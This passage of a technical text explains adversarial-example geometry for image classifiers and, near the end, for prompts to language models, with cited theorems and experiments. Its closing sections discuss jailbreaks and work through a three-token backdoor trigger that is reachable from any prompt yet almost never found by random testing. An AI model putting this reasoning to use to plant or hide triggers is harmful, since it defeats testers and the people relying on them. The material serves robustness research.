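This version of the formula comes from Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, who corrected an exponent in the original theorem. If the class is spread evenly over the whole cube, U is 1, and a distance of 1 is enough to reach a failure from 99.3% of its members. But if U is above about 145, the formula gives a negative number at that distance, so it guarantees nothing. U is always that large for a class confined to less than 1/145 of the cube's volume, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that real image classes are far too confined for the bound to apply.

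*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) gives a result for data that need not fill the cube. It assumes that a generator makes each picture from a list of d independent normal random numbers. The generator must be smooth, meaning that moving the list by some distance moves the picture by at most L times that distance. If no label covers more than half of the generated pictures, a change of length 2L can alter the label of more than 80% of them, for any classifier. When the pictures have a typical length of about √d, this change is small relative to the pictures if L is much smaller than √d.

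They also prove that if two classifiers rarely disagree, they must share many of these vulnerable pictures, and a single change to one of those pictures alters both labels. This may help explain the 2013 finding that digits altered to fool one network often fooled others.

However, a changed label is a failure only if the true label stays the same. A perfect classifier also has boundaries between its labels, and under these assumptions most pictures would lie close to them. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the theorem would also apply to human vision. If people keep giving the same answer under all such small changes, a smooth generator with a large d cannot be an accurate model of natural pictures.

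## Why random noise around an input rarely finds the nearby failure

Suppose a tester takes one input that the model handles correctly and repeatedly adds random noise to it. The nearest failure is at distance r, and each perturbation has length s. How likely is a perturbation to cause a failure?

### A flat boundary

The simplest case is a flat boundary, where the failures are all the points beyond a plane at distance r. A perturbation then causes a failure only if it moves the input by more than r in one particular direction, straight towards the plane. A random perturbation spreads its length over all n dimensions. Like the height of a random point on a sphere, its component in any one direction is nearly normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s/√n. Therefore

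probability of a failure ≈ 1 − Φ(r√n/s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x.

For a CIFAR-10 picture, n is 3,072 and √n is 55.4. If the noise is ten times as long as r, the distance to the failure, a typical perturbation moves the picture only 0.18r towards the plane or away from it. Crossing the plane takes a move of 5.5 standard deviations, which happens about 1.5 times in 100 million. A tester would need about 200 million tries for a 95% chance of seeing one failure.

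A chosen change is more likely to cause a failure than a random change of the same length because all its parts push the output in the same direction. Imagine a classifier that adds up an image's 3,072 colour values and changes its label if the total rises by 30. Raising every value by 0.01 adds 30.7 and changes the label. Raising or lowering each value by 0.01 at random is a change of the same length, but the rises and falls mostly cancel, and the total typically moves by about 0.55. A real network weights the values unequally, but an attacker who knows the network can calculate which way to move each one.

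The table shows how the answer depends on the number of dimensions.

| Length of noise | 3 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions | 150,528 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10r | 45% | 1.5 in 100 million | below 10⁻³²⁸ |
| 24r | 48% | 1.0% | 4 × 10⁻⁵⁹ |
| 50r | 49% | 13% | 4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 100r | 49.5% | 29% | 5 in 100,000 |

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves an upper bound on the probability of crossing the plane without relying on the normal approximation. If the noise is uniform in a ball of radius s, with s at least r, the probability is at most ½(1 − r²/s²)^(n/2). For CIFAR-10 and s = 10r, this bound is about 1 in 10 million.

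### The two-ball model

The flat-boundary formula takes the distance r as given. Sutton and colleagues also built a model of the data in which nearly every input is close to the classifier's boundary, yet the classifier is accurate and random noise rarely makes it misclassify an input.

The data consist of two classes. Each lies inside a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the balls are 2ε apart along the first axis, at −ε and +ε. The probability density of each class is nowhere more than A times that of a uniform draw from its ball. The classifier looks only at the sign of the first coordinate. Three theorems then hold:

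1. **Accuracy.** For any ε above 0, the failure rate is at most ½A(1 − ε²)^(n/2).
2. **Vulnerability.** For any δ between ε and 1 + ε, the share of points that no change of length δ or less can turn into failures is at most ½A(1 − (δ − ε)²)^(n/2).
3. **Resistance to noise.** For any δ above ε, a random point with noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius δ is a failure with probability at most A(1 − (ε/(1 + δ))²)^(n/2).

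If A, ε and δ stay fixed, with δ greater than ε, all three limits shrink exponentially as n grows. This is again because a random point in a high-dimensional ball has a first coordinate very close to that of the centre. Noise therefore hardly moves the input toward the boundary, and nearly every sampled point stays on the correct side, about ε from the boundary.

With uniform classes (A = 1), ε = 0.05 and n = 150,528, the failure rate is below 10⁻⁸². The share of points that no change of length 0.1 can turn into failures is also below 10⁻⁸². Adding noise of length 0.5, ten times ε, produces a failure with probability below 10⁻³⁶. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, the first two bounds rise to 1.1% and the third to 18%. The 18% bound is loose, since the normal approximation puts the actual failure rate at about 0.7% with the noise and 0.3% without it.

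Noise rarely finds the nearby failure only if there is a large enough gap between the typical point and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues show this with a variant whose classes are two half-balls that meet along their flat faces. A typical point is only about 1/√n from that boundary, and noise moves it by a similar amount in that direction. Noise of length 0.5 therefore causes a failure about 15% of the time, however large n is. In the flat-boundary formula, too, noise starts to find failures regularly only when its length s is roughly √n times the distance r to the boundary.

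The results extend to other distributions and to moderately uneven boundaries. But the condition on A excludes any class that lies on a thin surface inside its ball. Such a class has no density in the full space, so the three theorems don't apply to it.

### Two thousand random tries per picture

To see whether real networks behave like this, Sutton and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into its 45 pairs of classes and trained a separate network on each pair. On average, the networks labelled 94.09% of test pictures correctly. For each correctly labelled picture, the researchers computed the direction in which the network's loss rose fastest, and tried 256 lengths up to 5 in that direction. This simple attack succeeded on about 90% of the pictures, averaged over the 45 entries in the paper's table. (The text of the paper gives 79.48%, which doesn't match the table.)

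They then added 2,000 random perturbations to each vulnerable test picture, at 1, 2, 5 and 10 times the length of the successful attack. The table shows the share of these pictures on which at least one of the 2,000 perturbations caused an error.

| Noise compared with the attack | Average over 45 networks | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 0.05% | 0% | 0.26% |
| 2 times | 0.2% | 0% | 1.47% |
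| 5 times | 3.6% | 0.10% | 16.57% |
| 10 times | 27.8% | 4.73% | 58.79% |

Random noise is a poor way to find these failures. Even at ten times the length, 2,000 tries produced no failure for most of the vulnerable pictures. But the flat-boundary formula predicts that noise will succeed for only 0.003% of them, which is too low by a factor of thousands.

One likely reason is that the length of the attack overestimates r. The attack searched in only one direction, so the nearest failure could be closer. If the true distance were 0.61 times the length of the attack, the formula would give 2,000 tries an even chance of finding a failure.

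Another possible reason is that the boundary curves. Suppose it curves around the picture like the inside of a sphere with a radius of 50r. Noise of length 10r moves the picture mostly sideways, and at that distance the boundary has curved inward by about r, which is enough to reach the noisy picture. Half of all perturbations would then cause a failure. A curve too slight to notice near the picture can therefore make the prediction wrong for long noise.

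In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the decision boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images. They searched for the shortest change that caused an error, then for the shortest one perpendicular to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. The distance to the boundary grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next, and the boundary was usually close in random mixtures of those directions too. They conclude that adversarial examples are not isolated points, which is further evidence against taking the comparison with the rational numbers literally.

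Fifty directions are still few out of 3,072. Random noise puts only about 13% of its length into them, so noise as long as the nearest attack moves the picture very little in those directions. Noise ten times as long moves it about 1.3 times the length of that attack within them, which may help explain the errors at that noise length. Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary curved towards the picture in some directions and away from it in others, and that it curved more in the 50 chosen directions than in random ones.

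Larger pictures show the effect of dimension. Sutton and colleagues ran the same test on two ready-made ImageNet classifiers with 150,528 input values. The attack fooled them on 94.2% and 97.07% of the pictures they had labelled correctly. Random noise ten times as long as the attack's perturbation caused an error on only 2.5% and 1.4% of the pictures where the attack succeeded, and shorter noise on practically none.

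### From errors under noise to the nearest failure

Noise tests are far more informative when they do produce errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, read the flat-boundary formula backwards. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each colour value, so that its length is about σ√n, and let μ be the share of noisy copies that the model gets wrong. Then

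distance to the nearest failure = σ · z(μ)

where z(μ) is again the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability μ. In their example, a model gets 1% of noisy copies wrong when σ is 0.1. For a CIFAR-10 picture, this noise has a length of about 5.54, and the formula puts the nearest failure at 0.23, about 24 times closer.

Tests of the prediction used three CIFAR-10 models and two ImageNet models. They measured the noise level that produced 1% errors on each test picture, then used a gradient-based search to look for the nearest failure. For most pictures, the distance to that failure was close to the predicted distance. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, noise with σ = 0.08 produced the label "miniature poodle" in 0.1% of tries. The formula predicts that label at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted search found it at 0.189. However, the formula covers only one boundary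 at a time, and a search for any wrong label found "indri", a kind of lemur, at a distance of 0.024.

This is consistent with the finding that noise is inefficient, because both follow from the same formula. Sutton and colleagues used noise up to ten times the length of the attack, but in 3,072 dimensions a 1% error rate requires noise about 24 times as long as the distance to the failure. Between those lengths, the probability of an error rises from about one in a hundred million to one in a hundred.

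If the boundary is flat, a noise test with no errors also gives a minimum distance to the nearest failure. If 10,000 noisy copies with σ = 0.1 produce no error, the rule of three puts μ below 3 in 10,000, and the nearest failure must be at least 0.34 away. Raising that minimum to 0.54 takes about 100 million copies with no errors, so at a fixed noise level, extra tests increase it very little.

Without the assumption of a flat boundary, even frequent errors under noise don't guarantee a failure very close to the original picture. Suppose a model fails on every input more than 5 units from a certain picture and on nothing closer. Noise of length 5.54 then causes an error almost every time, but the nearest failure is 5 units away. Ford and colleagues use an isoperimetric inequality for normal distributions to prove that, for any model, at least half of the noisy copies themselves lie within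 σ · z(μ) of a failure. For the five models they tested, the noisy pictures were about as far from failures as this limit allows at each model's error rate.

The link between resisting small chosen changes and resisting random noise can fail in practice. A digit classifier hardened with adversarial training resisted small chosen changes better than an ordinary classifier, but with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3 it labelled only 78.2% of digits correctly, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary one. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat, because the classifier seems to have learned to convert grey values to black or white at a threshold.

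Testing with random noise can still show that a defence doesn't work. Several published defences had seemed to work only because they disrupted the gradients that attack programs follow. Ford and colleagues tested them with Gaussian noise, which needs no gradients, and none did better than an undefended model.

### Training on noisy pictures

If errors under noise and nearby failures are connected, training a model on noisy pictures should move failures farther from the input. The formula suggests that the gain will be small, because cutting the error rate under a given noise from 1% to 0.01% moves a flat boundary to only 1.6 times its original distance.

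Sutton and colleagues retrained networks for nine of their 45 pairs with random noise added to the training pictures. At the highest noise level, they shifted each colour value by a random amount of up to 1, the whole range from black to full brightness. Average test accuracy fell from 93.3% to 84.1%, while the attack still succeeded on about 90% of correctly labelled test pictures. That success rate is a coarse measure because it counts any attack of length up to 5. But the average length of a successful attack rose only from 0.91 to 1.01, and with the mildest noise it fell to 0.51.

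Ford and colleagues had more positive results with noise training, which made failures more distant on average, although adversarial training increased the distance more. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) found a much larger benefit on an artificial vision task with practically unlimited training data. Restricting the attacker to realistic pictures removed 90% of adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The supply of ordinary photographs is limited, and one network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy CIFAR-10 pictures labelled 99.9% of its noisy training pictures correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test pictures.

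*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods across 229 models. The table gives its results for one network design, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The noise columns show the average share of random perturbations that left the label correct, counting only pictures that the model labeled correctly without noise.

| Training | Unaltered pictures | AutoAttack | Noise up to 0.03 per value | Noise up to 0.12 per value |
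|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 0.0% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| With adversarial examples | 83.83% | 46.34% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

Training with random noise reduced errors under the milder noise by more than half, yet AutoAttack still fooled the network on every picture. Adversarial training helped against both the milder noise and AutoAttack, but it lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by 11 percentage points. A tester who used only the milder noise would see scores of 99.12% and 99.63% for these two networks and could easily conclude that they were about equally safe.

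## Whether real data have this geometry

The theorems about spheres and cubes assume that inputs spread out over the whole space. Photographs don't, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours. Suppose a CIFAR-10 picture consisted of 1,536 pairs of neighbouring values that never differed by more than 0.05 within a pair. Each pair would then occupy about a tenth of its unit square, and all such pictures together would occupy about 10⁻¹⁵⁵³ of the cube.

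*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that high-dimensional geometry alone probably doesn't explain adversarial examples in practice.

### Localised classes

A class of inputs is *localised* if nearly all its probability lies in a set whose volume is exponentially small in the number of dimensions n. In the definition by Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, some set S must contain at least 1 − δ of the class's probability and satisfy

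volume of S ≤ C · e^(−nε)

for given constants C, ε and δ. Pal and colleagues call such classes "concentrated". Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues changed the word to "localized" to avoid confusion with concentration of measure, which is about how close most points are to any large set. Localisation is about how little room the data take up.

Pal and colleagues prove that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. "Robust" here means that at most a share δ of inputs are failures or can become failures through a change of Euclidean length ε. They scale the data to fit in a ball of radius 1 and assume that no such change leaves the ball. The proof has three steps:

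1. At least one class, say "cat", must meet the standard. Let A be the region the model labels "cat", and let S be the part of A that lies more than ε from any other label. S contains at least 1 − δ of the cats.
2. If we add to S all points within ε of it, the result still fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which is closely related to the isoperimetric inequality, the n-th root of A's volume is therefore at least the n-th root of S's volume plus that of a ball of radius ε.
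3. A fits inside the ball of radius 1, so the n-th root for the small ball is at least ε times the one for A. Therefore the volume of S is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ times the volume of A, which is less than e^(−nε) times it.

With n = 3,072 and ε = 0.1, the safe part S takes up less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ of the volume of the region labelled "cat". Nearly all of a high-dimensional region's volume lies close to its surface, so a class whose examples all lie away from the surface must occupy very little of the region.

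How informative the theorem is depends on the classifier. Pal and colleagues give the example of data that are 95% dogs and 5% cats. A model that always answers "dog" is robust for 95% of inputs, and its "dog" region is the whole ball. The theorem adds nothing in this case, because the assumption that the data keep a distance ε from the edge already confines them to a fraction (1 − ε)ⁿ of the ball's volume.

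Localisation isn't sufficient for robustness, because all the classes could occupy the same small set. Pal and colleagues therefore add a second condition, that at most a share γ of each class lies within 2ε of the sets where the other classes are localised. There is then a robust classifier that fails under attack at a rate of at most δ + γ. In the simplest case, where the sets are more than 2ε apart, this classifier labels every point within ε of a class's set as that class.

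One of their examples uses the sphere, where the distance bounds seemed hardest to avoid. Half of the inputs belong to a class that lies within 0.1 of a fixed point, and the other half are spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In 500 dimensions, the first class occupies less than 10⁻⁵⁰⁰ of the area. A flat cut through the sphere separates the classes perfectly, and only about 5% of all inputs are within 0.01 of the cut.

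These results show that robust classifiers exist, but they don't show that training will find them. For the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, comparing a point's length with 1.15 gives the right answer every time and tolerates any change shorter than 0.15, but the trained networks did not learn this rule in 500 dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes a theorem about learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data suffice to identify it, but no efficient algorithm that learns only from statistical averages over the data can find it.

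Localisation also doesn't rule out concentration of measure along the surface on which the data lie. A sphere has no volume in the space around it, so inputs on a sphere are as localised as they could be, yet the distance bound still applies. The n in the bound is then the number of dimensions of the data's surface. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) puts this at about 20 for a CIFAR-10 class. On a sphere in 20 dimensions, a failure rate of 1% guarantees only that the average distance to a failure is at most about half the radius, compared with a tenth of the radius in 500 dimensions. If photographs vary in so few ways, this kind of concentration can't explain failures a few colour steps away.

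### The same pictures at several resolutions

Pal and colleagues argue that natural image classes must be localised because people recognise them robustly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation directly and tested whether failures get closer to the inputs as the number of dimensions rises, using the same pictures at every size to keep the content constant. Their three collections were VegSeed (4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed), Food-30 (15,000 photographs of 30 dishes) and ResynthDB (17,411 pictures from ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator).

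To estimate a class's volume, they drew the smallest box around its pictures, with sides along the directions in which the pictures vary independently. They then computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

so that the box has volume e^(−λn), and its sides have a geometric mean of e^(−λ). The average λ for VegSeed classes rose from 0.80 for pictures 32 pixels wide to 2.91 for pictures 96 pixels wide. The typical side of the box therefore shrank from 0.45 to 0.05, and its volume from about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷ to about 10⁻³⁴⁹⁴¹. Over the same range, λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for Food-30 and from 1.28 to 2.70 for ResynthDB.

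The growth in λ may be partly an artefact, because too few pictures make a box look thinner than the class really is. A box has zero volume unless it contains more pictures than it has dimensions, and at 96 pixels the number of dimensions, n, is 27,648. The collections have only a few hundred or a few thousand pictures per class, so the researchers made at least 30,000 per class by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering the originals. The number of pictures per dimension still fell from about ten to about one as the picture size increased.

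Much of the localisation is also common to all the pictures in a collection. At 96 pixels, λ was 2.31 for VegSeed as a whole, compared with 2.91 for the average class. Small boxes can overlap, so we can't tell from this measurement whether the classes are far enough apart to meet Pal and colleagues' second condition. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider that condition practically impossible to check for real images.

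The estimates show why Shafahi and colleagues' theorem about the cube guarantees nothing here. If a class fits into a volume of e^(−λn), its probability density must reach at least e^(λn) somewhere. The theorem then gives a useful guarantee only for distortions above roughly √(λ/π). With λ = 0.80, this threshold is 0.5, or half the range from black to full brightness. Real attacks typically need distortions between 0.001 and 0.01.

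For the attacks, the researchers used pictures 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels wide. They trained four network designs in four ways: normally, with adversarial training, and with each of two filters meant to remove an attacker's changes. Repeating this for three collections of pictures at all four sizes produced 192 networks. For each network, they found the distortion at which the attack succeeded on 90% of the pictures the network had labelled correctly. The table gives the result for the most resistant network in each case, in steps on the 0-to-255 scale.

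| Collection | 64 pixels (n = 12,288) | 128 pixels (n = 49,152) | 256 pixels (n = 196,608) | 400 pixels (n = 480,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed | 6.6 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Food-30 | 4.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| ResynthDB | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.65 | 0.45 |

The change needed per colour value fell steadily as the pictures got larger, by a factor of 2.4 to 4.8 overall. (A typical change of 0.45 steps is so small that saving the picture in the usual 8-bit format would erase many of the changes.)

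In Euclidean distance, though, the failures of these networks moved farther away. For VegSeed the distance rose from 2.9 to 4.6, because the number of values grew 39-fold. If the distance had stayed constant, as the theorem for the cube would suggest, the distortion would have fallen by a factor of 6.2. If larger pictures were enlarged copies of small ones, and the attacker's changes grew with them, the distortion would not have fallen at all. The measured results lie between the two, except that some undefended networks did worse than a constant distance would imply. For one trained on ResynthDB, the distortion fell by a factor of 11.

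The data violate the theorems' assumptions, but failures still get closer by the measure that matters to someone viewing the image. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the structure of the data or the networks themselves.

### Networks that are too linear

In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued that deep networks are vulnerable because of their design. Designers choose nearly linear components because they are easy to train, and in a linear classifier many small harmful changes add up, as in the earlier example of adding up colour values. Moving each of n values by ε in the harmful direction shifts the score by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight.

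"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" tested whether deep networks behave almost linearly. It computed how the error responds to each input value, then moved every value by ε in the direction that should increase the error, all in a single step. On handwritten digits with ε = 0.25, the error rate was 99.9% for a simple linear classifier and 89.4% for a deep network. A highly irregular network would be harder to fool with one straight step. On this account, the failures near an image fill the region beyond a nearly flat boundary, so they occupy a large volume.

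Tanay and Griffin raised three objections. The first is that the score also grows with n, so the attacker's effect relative to the score stays the same. They enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels across and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the distortion needed to fool each on 99% of digits was about 0.16.

Their second objection is that a linear classifier can have no adversarial examples. In their example, every picture has random static on the left half, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half. To change its answer, an attacker has to turn the right half from black to a shade past mid-grey, which people would also notice.

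The third is that linear classifiers fail differently from deep networks. The changes that fool linear classifiers on 3s and 7s are visible and look like an average 3 minus an average 7, whereas the changes that fool deep networks on photographs look like faint static.

The second and third objections show that linearity alone can't predict which classifiers will be fragile, or how fragile. The first is weaker. An enlarged digit contains almost no new information, but a photograph at higher resolution contains new detail, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that the distortion needed does fall as the resolution of real pictures rises. The first objection also doesn't undermine the explanation of why chosen changes work better than random ones, since that advantage grows like √n even if the score grows too.

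### Boundaries that lie close to the data

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation, a boundary tilted close to the data, doesn't require the data to lie on a perfectly thin surface. Tilting the boundary towards a direction in which the data hardly vary has almost no effect on how the data are classified. In their worked example, the variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 degrees to 81 degrees towards the second direction changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point. They attribute the most extreme tilting to overfitting and found that, for linear classifiers, stronger regularisation (a penalty in training that discourages extreme weights) prevents it.

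Their analysis covers only linear classifiers. In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel proposed a similar picture for deep networks. They assume that natural images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the input space. Early in training, the network's decision boundary moves close to this whole surface. It then forms shallow dimples, passing just below the surface at pictures of one class and just above it at pictures of the other. This is easier to learn than a boundary that cuts steeply through the surface between the classes, and training never penalises the network's behaviour away from the surface.

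To test the model, Shamir and colleagues tracked a CIFAR-10 network during training. The average distance from test images to the boundary fell quickly in the first few passes through the data and then levelled off. They also approximated the surface of natural images with a second network and split each attack into a part along the surface and a part pointing away from it. The part pointing away was almost enough to change the label by itself, while the part along the surface had hardly any effect. Attacks confined to the surface needed larger changes, and these made sense to a viewer, for example shortening an airplane's wings to make it look like a bird.

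One detail of the model fits later measurements less well. Shamir and colleagues describe adversarial training as deepening the dimples, which should make the boundary curve more sharply. But Paiton and colleagues found that adversarial training makes the boundary flatter, both close to test pictures and midway between them.

### Fragile features

Another explanation, which Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019, is that networks use patterns that really do predict the label but that a small change can reverse. People ignore or never notice these patterns. Shamir and colleagues describe the main experiment in a version with two classes, cats and guacamole:

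1. Train a network to tell pictures of cats from pictures of guacamole.
2. Alter every training picture slightly so that this network gives it the other label.
3. Train a new network on the altered pictures only, with the wrong labels. Everything that looks like a cat now has the label "guacamole", and the reverse.
4. Test the new network on ordinary, unaltered pictures.

The new network labels a large share of ordinary cat pictures as cats, although none of the training pictures labeled "cat" looked like one. The small changes must therefore contain information about real cats. This is hard to reconcile with failures lying in accidental specks scattered around the input space, because specks peculiar to the first network would not help the second classify ordinary pictures.

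Shamir and colleagues explain the result without fragile features. The altered cats all lie slightly to one side of the surface and the altered guacamole to the other, so a boundary fitted to them nearly matches the original. Shamir and colleagues consider the two explanations largely compatible and say the fragile features correspond to directions that point away from the surface.

### Random networks

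If the networks are the cause, failures might be close to inputs even before training. Daniely (2025), in *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities*, proves this for several kinds of network with random weights. The result applies to any fixed input, and the probability comes from the random choice of weights, so it needs no assumption about how the data are distributed.

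In the simplest case, the network's first layer connects every unit to all n input values, n is even, and the units treat positive and negative values symmetrically. The network's answer is the sign of its output. For any input and any number τ, with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−τ²/32), either the output is exactly zero or some change of at most τ/√(n − 2) times the input's length reverses the answer. With n = 150,528 and τ = 14, a change of 3.6% of the input's length is enough with probability 99.6%.

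The proof relies on the fact that rotating the input has the same effect as rotating the first layer's random weights. A fixed input therefore behaves like a random choice among all its rotated copies. The network gives one answer on half of those copies and the opposite answer on the other half. Concentration of measure also holds for rotations, so a random copy is nearly always close to one with the opposite answer.

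The theorem is about random networks, which haven't learned anything, so it doesn't establish that trained networks fail for this reason. For convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, its guarantee also depends on how many values the input has at each position. An ordinary colour picture has only three, which is too few for the guarantee to be informative.

### Scattered pockets or one large region

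The explanations differ in where they place failures and how much room they give them.

| Explanation | Where the failures lie | How much room they take up |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the rational numbers | In specks scattered near every input | None |
| Too-linear networks | Beyond a nearly flat boundary | A large part of the input space |
| Tilted boundary | Beside the data, in directions where the data hardly vary | Up to about half of the space |
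| Dimpled boundary | Just off the surface of natural images, on either side | Large regions on both sides |
| Fragile features | Wherever weak but predictive patterns point to the wrong label | Unspecified, but broad if many pictures share the patterns |
| Random networks | On the other side of a boundary close to any given input | About half of the input's rotated copies |

Only the comparison with the rational numbers requires failures to lie in thin, scattered pockets. The mislabelled training examples that Belkin and colleagues studied would also produce scattered failures, but each failure region would have some volume. Every other explanation in the table works with a single large failure region beside the data, and the theorems about spheres and cubes allow either arrangement.

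Salvatore and colleagues present evidence for large regions. To sample the inputs to which a network assigns a given label with more than 90% confidence, they started from random static and adjusted the picture until the network reached that confidence. They then measured the samples' effective number of dimensions, which is highest when the samples vary equally in all directions. It was about 3,060 out of 3,072 for the unprotected CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. Across 18 networks, the number was lower for those that resisted attacks better, but even the most resistant had about 250.

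The number of dimensions Salvatore and colleagues measured can't establish their conclusion that each label's region fills nearly all of the input space and is therefore close to every picture. Ten labels share the cube, so on average each has at most a tenth of it. The number of dimensions also isn't a measure of volume. The points of the cube with rational coordinates have zero volume, but samples spread evenly among them would have a measured dimension of 3,072, the maximum. The high measurement may also come from the static used as a starting point, which varies in every direction. If the network needs only a small adjustment to become confident about static, the adjusted samples are still static.

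Better evidence against scattered pockets comes from experiments that follow failures from one place to another. Goodfellow and colleagues found long unbroken stretches of failures, and Paiton and colleagues found that the boundary is close in many directions at once. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that attackers can also choose which wrong label a network gives, using on average only 1.5 to 2 times the distortion needed to cause any wrong label. The relabelling experiment also showed that what a network learns from one set of failures carries over to ordinary pictures.

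The two arrangements call for different tests. If failures lay in separate pockets, a tester would have to search around each input, and finding a change that fooled the model on one input would not help with the next. If failures fill a large region beside the data, the tester can reuse a change found on one input on others. In the earlier example of a tilted boundary, where the model returns the sign of a − 100b, adding 0.01 to b makes the model wrong about every data point with a between 0 and 1. A tester could also find the model's failures by sampling outside the data.

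## What closeness and rarity mean for prompts to language models

The inputs so far have been pictures or points in space, whose values can change by very small amounts. A language model reads *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (Maloyan, 2026) defines a language model's input space as the set of all finite sequences of tokens.

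If distance is the number of changed tokens, any two different prompts are at least 1 apart. So, as with digital pictures, a failure set is dense only if it contains every prompt. A smaller failure set can still be r-dense, but whether it is depends on which distance we use, and text has no single natural choice.

### Distances between prompts

*Edit distance* is the smallest number of single-token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one prompt into another. Counting characters or words instead of tokens can give a different distance, because a single wrong letter can make the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, break a word into several unrelated pieces. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that replacing a given share of a text's characters at random produced 4 to 10 times as much edit distance in tokens as dropping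 the same share of its words. Part of the gap arises because replacing 10% of characters changes about 41% of five-letter words.

Someone who wants an answer to a particular request may prefer to leave it intact and add text after it. The distance from the original prompt to the longer one is then the number of appended tokens, but appending can't turn the longer prompt back into the original. *AdaptDel* (2025) notes that edit distance is not symmetric if it allows insertions but not deletions. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that undoing r insertions takes r deletions.

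Measuring how close two prompts are in meaning requires another model, called an embedding model, which turns each prompt into a list of numbers. The distance between the prompts is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. Maloyan warns that the result depends on the embedding model, especially in specialised fields, so researchers should use the same one across studies or check whether another changes their conclusions.

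The three measures can disagree completely about the same change:

| Change to a prompt | Edit distance | Possible by appending text? | Close in meaning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "largest" with "smallest" | One word | No | No, the task is reversed |
| Reword the whole question | Up to the full length of the prompt | No | Yes |
| Add an irrelevant paragraph at the end | The length of the paragraph | Yes | Mostly |

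The first row makes the definition of an adversarial example hard to carry over to prompts. A small change to a picture rarely alters its true label, but changing one word of a text can change the right answer. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, 2025) gave language models 50 programming problems and swapped pivotal words, such as "max" for "min", up to ten times per problem. When the original function name stayed in place, 54% of the resulting programs no longer passed the tests for the original problem, which the paper counts as adapting to the change. The other 46% still solved the old problem, so the failure was giving the same answer after the question had changed. The models also failed 8% to 15% of the unaltered problems, so fewer than 54% may have adapted.

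Defining failure for harmful requests doesn't require a distance. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain that image researchers limited the size of a change because turning a cat into a dog is not an interesting attack. A harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt, so a "jailbreak", a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, can have any length and wording. Rando and colleagues conclude that such prompts have no meaningful limit comparable to the 8/255 limit for pictures. Testers still need a distance to ask whether failures lie near the prompts they have tried.

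### A three-token trigger

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and fails whenever a certain string of three tokens appears anywhere in the prompt. A backdoor planted by someone with access to the model's training may work like this. Anyone who knows the string can add it to any prompt, so every prompt is at most three token insertions from a failure, and the failure set is 3-dense in edit distance.

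It is also extremely rare among random prompts. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 998 places where the string could start. If every token is an independent, uniform draw from the vocabulary, the string appears at a given place with probability 1/100,000³, or 10⁻¹⁵. The probability that it appears somewhere is therefore about

998 × 10⁻¹⁵ ≈ 10⁻¹²

A tester would need about 3 trillion random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. Searching at random near a particular prompt is no better, because three random tokens added at the end form the trigger once in 10¹⁵ tries.

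A prompt is within three substitutions of a failure because the trigger works wherever it appears. The closeness therefore comes from how the failures are arranged, as it does for the rational numbers. On the high-dimensional sphere, similar closeness comes from concentration of measure. Concentration also applies to prompts of 1,000 independent tokens, but for a failure rate of 10⁻¹² it guarantees only that the average prompt is within about 118 substitutions of a failure.

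The failure rate rises with the length of the prompt, from about 10⁻⁹ at a million tokens to 63% at 10¹⁵ tokens.

### Infinitely long prompts

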